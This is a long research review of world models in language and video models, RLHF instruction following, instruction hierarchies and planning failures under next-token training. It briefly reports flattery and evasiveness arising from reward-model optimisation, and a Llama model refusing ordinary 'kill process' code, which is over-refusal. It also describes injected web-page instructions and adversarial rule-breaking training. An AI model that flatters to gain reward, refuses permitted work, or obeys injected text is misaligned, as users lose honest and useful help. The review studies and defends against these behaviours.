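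A probe can show that a model contains information, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc changed, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network used this board to choose moves, its predictions should now fit the altered board. The predictions did fit, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had stayed the same. The method also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, for which the network could not have memorised the right moves. Errors on those boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

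*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test on seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples.

These experiments show that prediction training can produce an encoding of a hidden situation and that a model can use it, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary text. As Spiegel points out, a list of Othello moves determines the whole board, but no description determines a whole physical scene. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on most commercial models because the developers don't share the activations. The developers can examine their own models, as Anthropic did when it studied how Claude counts the characters in a line.

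### Accurate orbits, wrong physics

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict where planets will go next also learns the law of gravity. The transformer had 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

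They then gave the model some further training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the answer:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version of the test, Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and not on distance, and other samples gave other formulas. A simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time from the same data.

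Unlike an ordinary probe, which measures what a classifier can extract from a model's activations, this test examines how the model generalises from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues also applied it to Othello, by assigning arbitrary labels to boards and training models on a few of them. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 on this measure, although 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves. It also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. This is the gap in the theoretical argument, since a model can predict the next legal move without distinguishing such boards.

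The paper also contains evidence that prediction training helps. When Vafa and colleagues trained the Othello transformer to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without the earlier training on moves. So what the model had learned was useful for a new task, even if it wasn't an exact representation of the board.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure on orbits to the way Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and giving each bin its own token. At the start of training, nothing in the model represented bin 3,500 as being next to bin 3,501, and it never fully learned which bins were adjacent. Without a good map of space, it could not compute the distances that Newton's law requires.

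Liu and colleagues instead gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that it would learn to correct small errors. The number of past positions they provided determined which physics the model learned. When they gave it the last 100 positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse in Kepler's description of the orbit almost perfectly, but the force less precisely. When they gave it only the last two, a linear probe could recover the force almost perfectly.

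However, the model with the longer history also predicted better, so lower loss favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. This suggests that prediction alone may not lead to the deepest explanation, at least when a shallower one predicts equally well or better. The result is limited because Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not test whether the model could apply the force to new problems.

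Neither study provides much evidence about commercial models, which are also trained on text about physics. Vafa and colleagues did run a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions of a planet in five solar systems, with ten force values per system, and asked for the missing values without mentioning that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. But a model that can apply Newton's law can still fail this test if it doesn't identify the values as forces, and the test covered only models from 2025.

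### Shortcuts and illegal chess moves

Critics often describe what these models learn as a bag of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Spiegel gives an example that researchers found in Othello-GPT: if B4 doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves, then B4 is empty. That rule is right in many games but not all. A model with enough such rules would appear to track the board until it was given an unusual game.

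In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves. On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. To test the models on unusual games, Balogh and Jelasity then had them play against an adversary that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

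Every model failed, including one trained on 16 million human games. The adversary forced that model into an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with a familiar opening, and in 86% after 60 random moves. Many of the models also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data. A program that tracked the pieces would not have this problem. More training data made the models harder to fool, so the result doesn't show that the problem would persist at every scale.

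A second adversary tried to confuse the probe that read the board from the model's activations. When this adversary provoked an illegal move from the model trained on human games, the move was also illegal on the board that the probe read in 81% of cases. In these cases, the activations contained the information needed to avoid the mistake. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board found by the probe had little or no effect on most of the models' moves.

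This finding may not contradict the Othello interventions, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, whereas Li and colleagues altered several layers, starting in the middle of the network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) argues that a transformer may build and use a world model over many layers. If so, the chess models could have used a representation of the board before the last layer. They still played illegal moves, whatever their activations contained, so the evidence for shortcuts in small models is strong. These models had 86 million parameters each. Commercial models are far larger and were trained on written chess rules as well as games.

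### Encoded but unused

A general AI also has to represent situations that were not in its training data, such as an unfamiliar piece of software. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They placed 16 unrelated words on a hidden four-by-four grid, moved at random between neighbouring words, and gave a model the list of words they passed through. As the list grew, the model's activations for neighbouring words became more alike, until they reflected the shape of the grid.

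To test whether the model could use the grid, the researchers then showed it several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two steps down, and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, open models got about 40% right. When the researchers wrote out the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75%, so learning the rule wasn't the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if a model has encoded it but doesn't use it for the task.

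GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Lepori and colleagues couldn't inspect these models' internals, so they couldn't tell as directly whether the models had failed to represent the grid or failed to use that representation. When asked to describe the hidden structure, Gemini often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size.

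Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found a fairly simple remedy, which is to put solved examples before the question. Each example had its own random walk, with the words in different places, so the model could not copy the answer. Accuracy improved on nine models from seven families. The probes could recover the grid equally well with and without the examples, but the model encoded it in a different set of directions among its activations when they were present. Erasing the grid also damaged the predictions more with the examples than without, which is evidence that the model was now using it.

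The same technique improved results on the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and on web tasks. A commercial model that gives a wrong answer may therefore still have the relevant representation, and might use it if given a better prompt.

### Predicting representations instead of tokens

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to change what models predict. He has argued that errors compound when a model generates one token at a time, but he also thinks a model should not have to learn unpredictable details. A model that predicts every pixel of a video, for example, must try to get the exact position of every leaf on a tree right. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a representation of the missing part of the video, which can leave out the positions of the leaves and keep the path of a thrown ball.

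The main example is a video model from Meta, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained on more than a million hours of internet video. LeCun is one of the co-authors. Training repeats these steps:

1. Software divides a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and removes some of them.
2. An encoder turns the remaining blocks into vectors, which are lists of numbers.
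3. A predictor takes these vectors and the positions of the missing blocks, and estimates a vector for each missing block.
4. A second encoder processes the whole clip, and the loss measures how far the estimates are from its vectors.

In symbols, the loss is

L = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the whole clip, Δ marks the missing positions, E and Ē are the two encoders, and P is the predictor. The double bars mean adding up the absolute differences. If the estimate for a block is (0.2, 0.9) and the second encoder gives (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

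If both encoders turned every clip into the same vector, the predictor would always be right and this loss would be zero, but the representation would be useless. Researchers call this collapse. It can't happen in the same way when the targets are tokens, because the text fixes them. V-JEPA 2 sets the second encoder's parameters to a running average of the first encoder's, rather than adjusting them to reduce the loss. The targets therefore change slowly, and training the first encoder can't simply make them all the same. This makes collapse less likely in practice but doesn't rule it out, because identical vectors would still give a loss of zero.

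To control a robot, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. The predictor takes the representation of the current frame and an action, and predicts the representation of the next frame. This is still next-step prediction, but of representations instead of tokens. A person supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new position. The software runs many action sequences through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal picture's representation. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the software plans again.

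Robot arms in two labs picked up and placed objects this way, although the training data included nothing from those robots. V-JEPA 2 correctly identified the action in 77.3% of clips on Something-Something v2, a test of motion understanding. On a test of predicting a person's next action in a kitchen, its top five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, a 44% relative improvement over the previous best model.

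Later results suggest that predicting in an abstract space is not enough on its own. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its representation around separate objects, succeeded in 86.1% of attempts on robot tasks built for the paper, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's model. The gap was widest for placing objects, where the success rates were 76.7% and zero. In *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), starting from a pretrained predictor raised the success rate from 52% to 68% for putting milk in a microwave, but lowered it from 78% to 64% for putting a bottle in a cabinet.

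Specifying goals is another practical difficulty. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales the approach up to 8 billion parameters, but researchers had to create a goal picture by running a preset robot motion and positioning the object by hand. Typing a request is much easier. To handle questions in words, Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, which makes JEPA look more like a complement to language models than a replacement.

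Researchers are also trying the idea on text. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. The added task is meant to produce the belief state that next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee. But *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) identifies two ways predicting internal states can fail. The states can collapse, or they can drift in directions that don't affect the output layer's predictions, so the drift can't be detected from the tokens.

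### Do different models converge?

If there is one best general-purpose representation, separately trained models might all arrive at it. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a true reality behind appearances. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues expect models to converge as they grow and improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. Rival developers would then end up with similar representations even without copying one another.

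Researchers compare two models by checking which items each model places close together, because the models' activations can't be compared number by number. Suppose an image model processes 1,000 photographs and a text model processes their captions. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, researchers list the photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the image model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the text model. If four items appear on both lists, the score is 0.4, and the average over all the photographs measures how similar the models are. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also describes stitching, which tests whether part of one model can work with part of another.

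Gröger and colleagues re-tested the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, partly because researchers often report the best match among many layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items and measuring how much similarity remained. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after this correction the trend toward greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures, but remained for nearest neighbours. For example, larger models became more alike in placing a wolf close to a dog, but not in how close they placed it.

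The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best match over all layers can remove a global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that, among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared designs and shared text, not to a common model of reality. It also finds that the similarity is concentrated in the layers that process the input and is greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. The comparison with untrained models is a good reason to distrust raw CKA scores, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, which predicts that trained models become more alike as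 they improve.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. Shared text plausibly explains the convergence when both models learn from language. It explains agreement between an image model and a text model less well, although people chose both the photographs and the captions.

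## Instruction following: from continuing text to doing what is asked

A base model may continue a request instead of answering it, as GPT-2 did with the question about the president in 1880. Suppose someone types "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", a sample prompt from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). On the web, that line might be the heading of an advice column, where a list of ideas would likely follow. It might also come from a sheet of writing exercises, where another exercise, such as "List five things you would tell your younger self", would be an equally good prediction even though it doesn't answer the request.

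Early users got around this by typing the beginning of a document that was likely to continue with what they wanted. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) gives the example "Once upon a time, a brave hero". To get a question answered, a user could type a few other questions with their answers, then add their own question and leave the answer blank. Instruction following means doing what a request asks, within its stated constraints, without the user having to set up the text this way.

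### Training on human comparisons

In 2022, OpenAI described a method for turning GPT-3, its base model from 2020, into a model that follows instructions. The company called the result InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. **Example answers.** The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such responses. The model was still learning to predict the next token, but from text in which an answer always follows a request.
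2. **A reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several responses from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from the first step answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training software adjusted the model's parameters to raise the scores.

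Contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the response the contractor preferred, and r_l is the score of the other one. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference r_w − r_l into a probability that a person would prefer the preferred response over the other. If r_w is 2 and r_l is 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the reward model reverses the scores, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

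People sometimes disagree about which response is better, and this limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings weren't used to train it.

The third step looks for the parameters that maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

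where x is a prompt, y is a response and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, from step one, gives to it. E means the average over prompts and over the responses that the model in training generates. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the starting model, and β sets the price of moving.

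Suppose the starting model gives a helpful response, which scores 2, 10% of the time and an evasive one, which scores 0, 90% of the time. The objective is highest when each response's probability is proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β). If β is 1, the helpful response gets a weight of 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74 and the evasive one gets 0.9, so the helpful response's probability rises to 45%. It rises to only 23% if β is 2, and to 86% if β is 0.5.

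If β is zero, training maximizes the reward model's score alone. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model can learn responses that score well but that people dislike. Milder side effects are common even with the penalty. The New Atlantis lists flattery, evasiveness, and long answers, which human reviewers tend to prefer to short ones with the same content. A Llama model from Meta refused to write code to "kill" a computer process, the ordinary term for stopping one. InstructGPT's training also lowered its scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing in ordinary next-token prediction on the kind of text GPT-3 had learned from.

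The contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model used its knowledge to answer the request, though it had no more knowledge than the large one. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT's response 85% of the time.

GPT-3 was at a disadvantage in that comparison because nobody had set it up to answer requests. Two of the researchers therefore each spent an hour competing to find the best text to put before a user's request. Against GPT-3 with the winning text, InstructGPT's share fell to 71%, which means that good prompting closed less than half of the gap.

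### Adding an ability or bringing one out

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities from prediction, and post-training only teaches it which style of text to produce. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) review the experiments for and against this hypothesis in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

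Supporters point to how little it takes to change a base model's behaviour. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned one into a strong instruction follower with only 1,000 example answers. Other researchers got good results by training added parameters that made up less than 1% of the model's total. In 2024, Lin and colleagues made a base model follow instructions using a carefully designed prompt, without changing any parameters.

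Critics reply that if the ability were already there, a little training should be enough to reach the highest possible score. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Nathan Lambert (2025) found that on many tasks, scores keep rising with much more training than that. (Researchers have the same argument about reasoning.)

The two sides are partly talking past each other, since a model can reach a good score quickly and its best score slowly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to put the evidence on one scale by measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score:

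C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : P, given θ, scores at least δ on task T }

The program P can use the model's parameters θ without counting them towards its length, but any prompt, training examples or extra parameters it adds do count. A thousand examples and a clever prompt are therefore two programs of different lengths. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the published figures are upper limits.

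One of the tasks was IFEval, a test of simple constraints such as word counts. With Olmo3 7B, an open model, the best score was 26.6% starting from random parameters and 68.5% starting from the base model. Reaching 68.5% took a program of about 3 megabytes, which is tiny compared with the terabytes of text used to train the model on prediction. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. This supports the view that post-training brings out an existing ability, because the base model needed only a small addition to reach a high score.

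Post-training also raised the best score, from 49.6% to 70.5% for SmolLM3, a smaller model. This suggests that post-training added an ability, though some of the gain may come from preparation for IFEval, since the post-training of both models included practice material for that test.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for the critics, because they trained on one set of constraints and tested on another. They gave an already post-trained model more reinforcement learning, with a program checking whether each response met its constraints. On new constraints about words, such as how often a word may appear, its score rose from 7% to 48%. The model could not have memorised how to meet these constraints, so it had probably improved at a general skill, such as keeping count while it writes.

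The evidence fits the view that instruction following has two parts. It takes little to get a base model to answer a request, whereas its ability to follow exact constraints improves with extensive training. The experiments don't settle whether that training creates the ability or makes a weak one reliable, and the difference may not matter to users.

### Constraints that a program can check

IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). A prompt might ask for a summary of at least 300 words that mentions a certain keyword. A short program can check each constraint, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the summary.

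IFEval is now saturated, with scores too close to the top to separate good models. Pyatkin and colleagues found in 2025 that even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. They attribute this partly to overfitting, since developers had been training on the same 25 types of constraint. The Nemotron-4 340B technical report, for example, describes combining IFEval's constraint types with new requests to produce training data.

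Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as writing two statements for every question. The requests come from real conversations with chatbots. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

Scores had risen considerably by May 2026, when Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, published a comparison. xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 77.1% and GPT-5.5 with 75.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored in the fifties, although it was close to the top in general ability. A staff member at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, told Ai2 that models from the same developer tend to score similarly, and that training on code and tools rarely makes models better at following instructions precisely.

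In the same article, Ai2 presented IFBench as a test that had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its overall index "due to saturation", saying it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. The company still runs the test on new models. In late 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page was 83.3%, from Grok 4.3, less than half a point above the best score in May. The leading models now score close together, but even the top one fails about one prompt in six.

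### Several instructions at once

Most prompts in these tests contain only one or two constraints, but people often want several things at once. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with conversations in which the user makes four to ten requests and adds at most three checkable constraints along the way. The model's last response has to satisfy all of them. To ensure every task was possible, Xu and colleagues kept only those that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts.

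Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models tested, satisfying every constraint in 48.4% of the conversations, compared with an average of 25.1%. The test didn't include OpenAI's leading models or Anthropic's Claude Fable series, so the best current score may be higher, but the test is far from saturated.

The number of constraints mattered much more than the length of the conversation. With three constraints, most models succeeded about a third as often as with one. A model that succeeded 41% of the time with one constraint would therefore succeed about 14% of the time with three, compared with 7% (0.41³) if it met each constraint independently. Letting a model reason before answering helped, with Qwen3.5 27B rising from 22.3% to 37.6%.

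In conversations of up to ten turns, models showed no sign of forgetting earlier constraints. Longer conversations may be different, since Xu and colleagues cite a 50-turn test in which accuracy fell as the conversation went on. That drop could also have causes other than forgetting. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) points out that a model can correctly repeat a constraint when asked and still break it in its next response. Similarly, Lepori and colleagues found inert representations, where a model encodes a structure but doesn't use it.

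These checks don't cover every request. *LIFT* (2026) notes that IFBench applies each constraint to the whole response, so it can't test a rule meant for one part, such as "no jargon in the introduction". Programs also can't judge tone or suitability for an audience. To score these qualities, Xu and colleagues averaged the scores given by three language models. Claude Opus 4.6 came first instead of Gemini, but it was also one of the three judges, so it was partly grading itself. Replacing one judge with another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking.

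### When instructions conflict

A model often receives instructions from several sources. The developer of a shopping assistant might tell it never to discuss competitors, a customer might ask about one, and a web page it opens might contain an instruction to recommend a certain brand. The model can't follow all of these instructions, so developers train it to use an order of priority, called an instruction hierarchy.

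OpenAI's order is system, developer, user and tool. The system message comes from the company that provides the model, and tool messages contain material such as search results. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the policy as a process of elimination. Start with the set B₀ of all possible responses, and let C_i be the responses that the i-th source would accept:

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if any response is in both sets, and otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

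Suppose the system message forbids revealing the PIN 1234, and the developer asks for answers in JSON, a data format. Responses that follow both instructions are in JSON and don't contain the PIN. If the user then asks for the PIN, none of these responses would comply, so the model declines the request, still in JSON.

To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues used a second model to write messages meant to make the first break a rule, and rewarded the first when a program confirmed that it had kept the rule. Because a model might learn to refuse whenever it sees a word like "password", the training also included harmless requests containing such words, and counted refusals as failures. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against the older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

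Other models vary widely, with overall scores from 32.9% to 97.8% across the 32 configurations that *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested on conflicting instructions. Some conflicts are indirect, as when the system message forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". On average, the models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's request over text from a tool only 69.6% of the time. The lower figure matters more for agents, which read a lot of text that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

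*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system message and the user. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others the source made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually obeyed the user, but its activations showed which of the two it would obey. Altering those activations raised its obedience to the system message from 13% to 53% without further training. The researchers tried this on only one model and four kinds of conflict, but it shows that this model could already obey the system message more often than it did.

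### What a request leaves out

People rarely state everything they want. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish a user's explicit intentions from implicit ones, such as not wanting invented facts, and they told their contractors to consider both. But the contractors hadn't written most of the prompts, so they could misjudge what a user meant, and the reward model would learn from their guesses.

Training a model on checkable constraints can make its answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Many models write a usable recipe but repeat words, while models trained on checkable constraints tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe, because their reward depends only on whether words repeat. One such model improved from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, while its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality,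 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward model based on human preferences, so that the quality of the recipe counts too.

Even when a model interprets a request correctly, the request may state a goal without the steps to reach it. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) has 77 long tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands into a computer. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 15 models, finished 37 of them, or 48.1%. Many failed runs made steady progress for hours, which suggests that the agent had interpreted the goal correctly. But it could not turn its partial solutions into a finished result.

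## Why next-token training can fail to teach planning

Planning means choosing the present step with later steps and the goal in mind. The writer of a detective story, for example, has to know who the murderer is before planting the first clue. Critics give two separate reasons why next-token prediction might be bad at planning: small errors pile up as a model writes, and a model may never learn to look ahead because training always shows it the correct earlier tokens.

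### Do small errors compound?

Suppose a model gets each token wrong with probability ε. If the errors are independent, the probability of writing n tokens without a mistake is

P(no mistakes) = (1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, the model would write a flawless 100-token answer 37% of the time and a flawless 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts.

The formula's arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions are strong. It treats every departure from one correct answer as an error, although most requests have many acceptable answers. It also assumes that errors are independent of each other and cannot be corrected.

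Dropping the last assumption changes the result a lot. Suppose a checker catches 90% of mistakes, never rejects a correct step, and makes the model try again after each mistake it catches. The error rate per step then falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the probability of 100 correct steps rises from 37% to 90%. Self-correction helps less if mistakes are hard to recognise or are discovered only much later.

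Checking also works only if the model has learned to predict good steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that next-token training can prevent a model from learning to do this.

### A puzzle with five arms

Researchers use the name teacher forcing for training on the true earlier tokens. To show how this can go wrong, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle on a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a centre. The model has to write the path from the centre to the end of one arm. Here is an example with five arms:

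- 50 → 12 → 83 → 47 → 31
- 50 → 64 → 29 → 95 → 18
- 50 → 41 → 33 → 76 → 58
- 50 → 90 → 22 → 67 → 15
- 50 → 36 → 71 → 14 → 88

The numbers are arbitrary labels that change with every puzzle. The model gets the 20 links in random order rather than grouped by arm (95 → 18, 50 → 64, 33 → 76 and so on), followed by the goal, say 58, and the centre, 50. The correct answer is 50, 41, 33, 76, 58.

The easy way to solve the puzzle is to start from the goal, 58. The only link into 58 comes from 76, the only link into 76 comes from 33, and the only link into 33 comes from 41. The first step from the centre must therefore be to 41.

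Teacher forcing splits the answer into separate questions:

| Path so far | Correct next number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 | Trace the arm back from 58 |
| 50, 41 | 33 | Find the link that starts at 41 |
| 50, 41, 33 | 76 | Find the link that starts at 33 |
| 50, 41, 33, 76 | 58 | Find the link that starts at 76 |

After the first step, the model can ignore the goal. It only has to find the link that starts at the latest number and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. To check that models had learned the cheat, the researchers placed each model on a randomly chosen arm and let it continue. In the example, a model placed on 64 would write 29, 95, 18, although the goal is 58. On five-armed graphs, the models followed whichever arm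 they were on at least 99.5% of the time.

Copying doesn't work for the first step, because five links start at 50. The model needs three correct look-ups in a row, from 58 to 76 to 33 to 41, and if any of them is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess. Suppose the model could try ten different operations for each look-up. Only one of the 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations would reduce the loss. With separate feedback on each look-up, it could find the right operations one at a time, in at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 tries.

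The later numbers in the path could have provided that feedback, but once the model can predict them by copying, they no longer help it learn the backward look-ups. Real training doesn't try combinations one by one, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge exceptions. For instance, all three look-ups here are the same operation, so a model that already tends to repeat an operation would have far fewer possibilities to search.

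In the experiments, the models behaved as predicted. They picked an arm at random and followed it correctly to the end, which gives the right path about one time in five when there are five arms. After training on 200,000 five-armed puzzles, a small transformer solved 19.1% of new ones, GPT-2 Large solved 19.4%, and Mamba, a recurrent network, solved 20.2%. Accuracy was about 49% with two arms and 8% to 10% with ten. The models had fitted the training puzzles perfectly, so they must have memorised the first steps in those puzzles without learning how to find the first step in a new one.

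Compounding errors can't explain this failure, because a small transformer rarely went wrong, even on paths of length 40, when Bachmann and Nagarajan gave it the correct first step. Removing the rest of the path from the training data didn't help, and GPT-2 Large then chose the right first step only 18.9% of the time. The first step is hard to learn on its own, and when a model learns to predict the later steps by copying, it loses feedback from them that could have made the first step easier to learn.

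For this particular puzzle, a program around the model could reject any path that doesn't end at 58 and ask for another. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore go too far when they argue that no such program can make up for a plan the model never learned. But trial and error soon takes many attempts. Ten five-way choices in a row, with no feedback until the end, allow nearly 10 million combinations.

### Changing what the model predicts

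The simplest remedy is to reverse the answer, so that the model learns to write 58, 76, 33, 41, 50. Every step is then a single look-up, and all three models solved at least 99% of the five-armed puzzles, which shows that they could learn the method. However, somebody has to know which order makes the task easy, and for a story or a business plan there may be no such order. Another remedy is written reasoning, which lets a model work backwards before it writes its answer.

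Bachmann and Nagarajan also hid the answer during training by replacing the true path in the input with dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every number from the puzzle alone. GPT-2 Large solved 99% of the five-armed puzzles this way, and it learned the later numbers before the earlier ones, which suggests it was working backwards from the goal. But the small transformer and Mamba, which had no earlier training on text, scored zero.

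Multi-token prediction is a less drastic change. The model still sees the true earlier tokens, but at each position it predicts the next N tokens instead of one:

L = −Σ_t Σ_k log p(x_{t+k} | x_1…x_t), for k from 1 to N

If N is 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss. If N is 4, the model at 50 must predict 41, 33, 76 and 58 before seeing any of them. It can copy 58 from the question, and it needs one lookup for 76, two for 33 and three for 41, so in principle it can earn partial credit again.

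*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) examined the smallest version of the puzzle, a graph with two arms and a three-number path. A two-layer transformer failed with next-token training but succeeded when it was also trained to predict the token after next. The successful model had learned to reason backwards from the goal. An eight-layer transformer trained on five-armed graphs showed the same attention patterns.

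Another approach is to stop favouring left-to-right order. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) hid a random share of the tokens in each training example and had the model predict them from the rest. In the star puzzle, this would sometimes hide 41 while showing 33, giving the model direct practice at stepping back one link. They mainly studied memory. A model that has only read "Paris is the capital of France" may be unable to name the capital of France, because it has never had to predict "Paris" from "France". On an artificial version of this problem, next-token training gave 100% accuracy in the original direction and 0% in reverse, while random hiding gave 100% in both. Kitouni and colleagues also report signs of better planning on a small graph task.

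Their method is a diffusion model that starts with hidden tokens and fills them in. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) applies such models to the star puzzle, where an ordinary model must trace the whole arm before writing its first step.

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, argue that predicting exact tokens several places ahead is too hard to be a good training exercise. Their method, token order prediction, keeps the next-token loss and adds a second task, which is to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. A token that next appears d places ahead, within a window of W places, gets the score

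y = W − d

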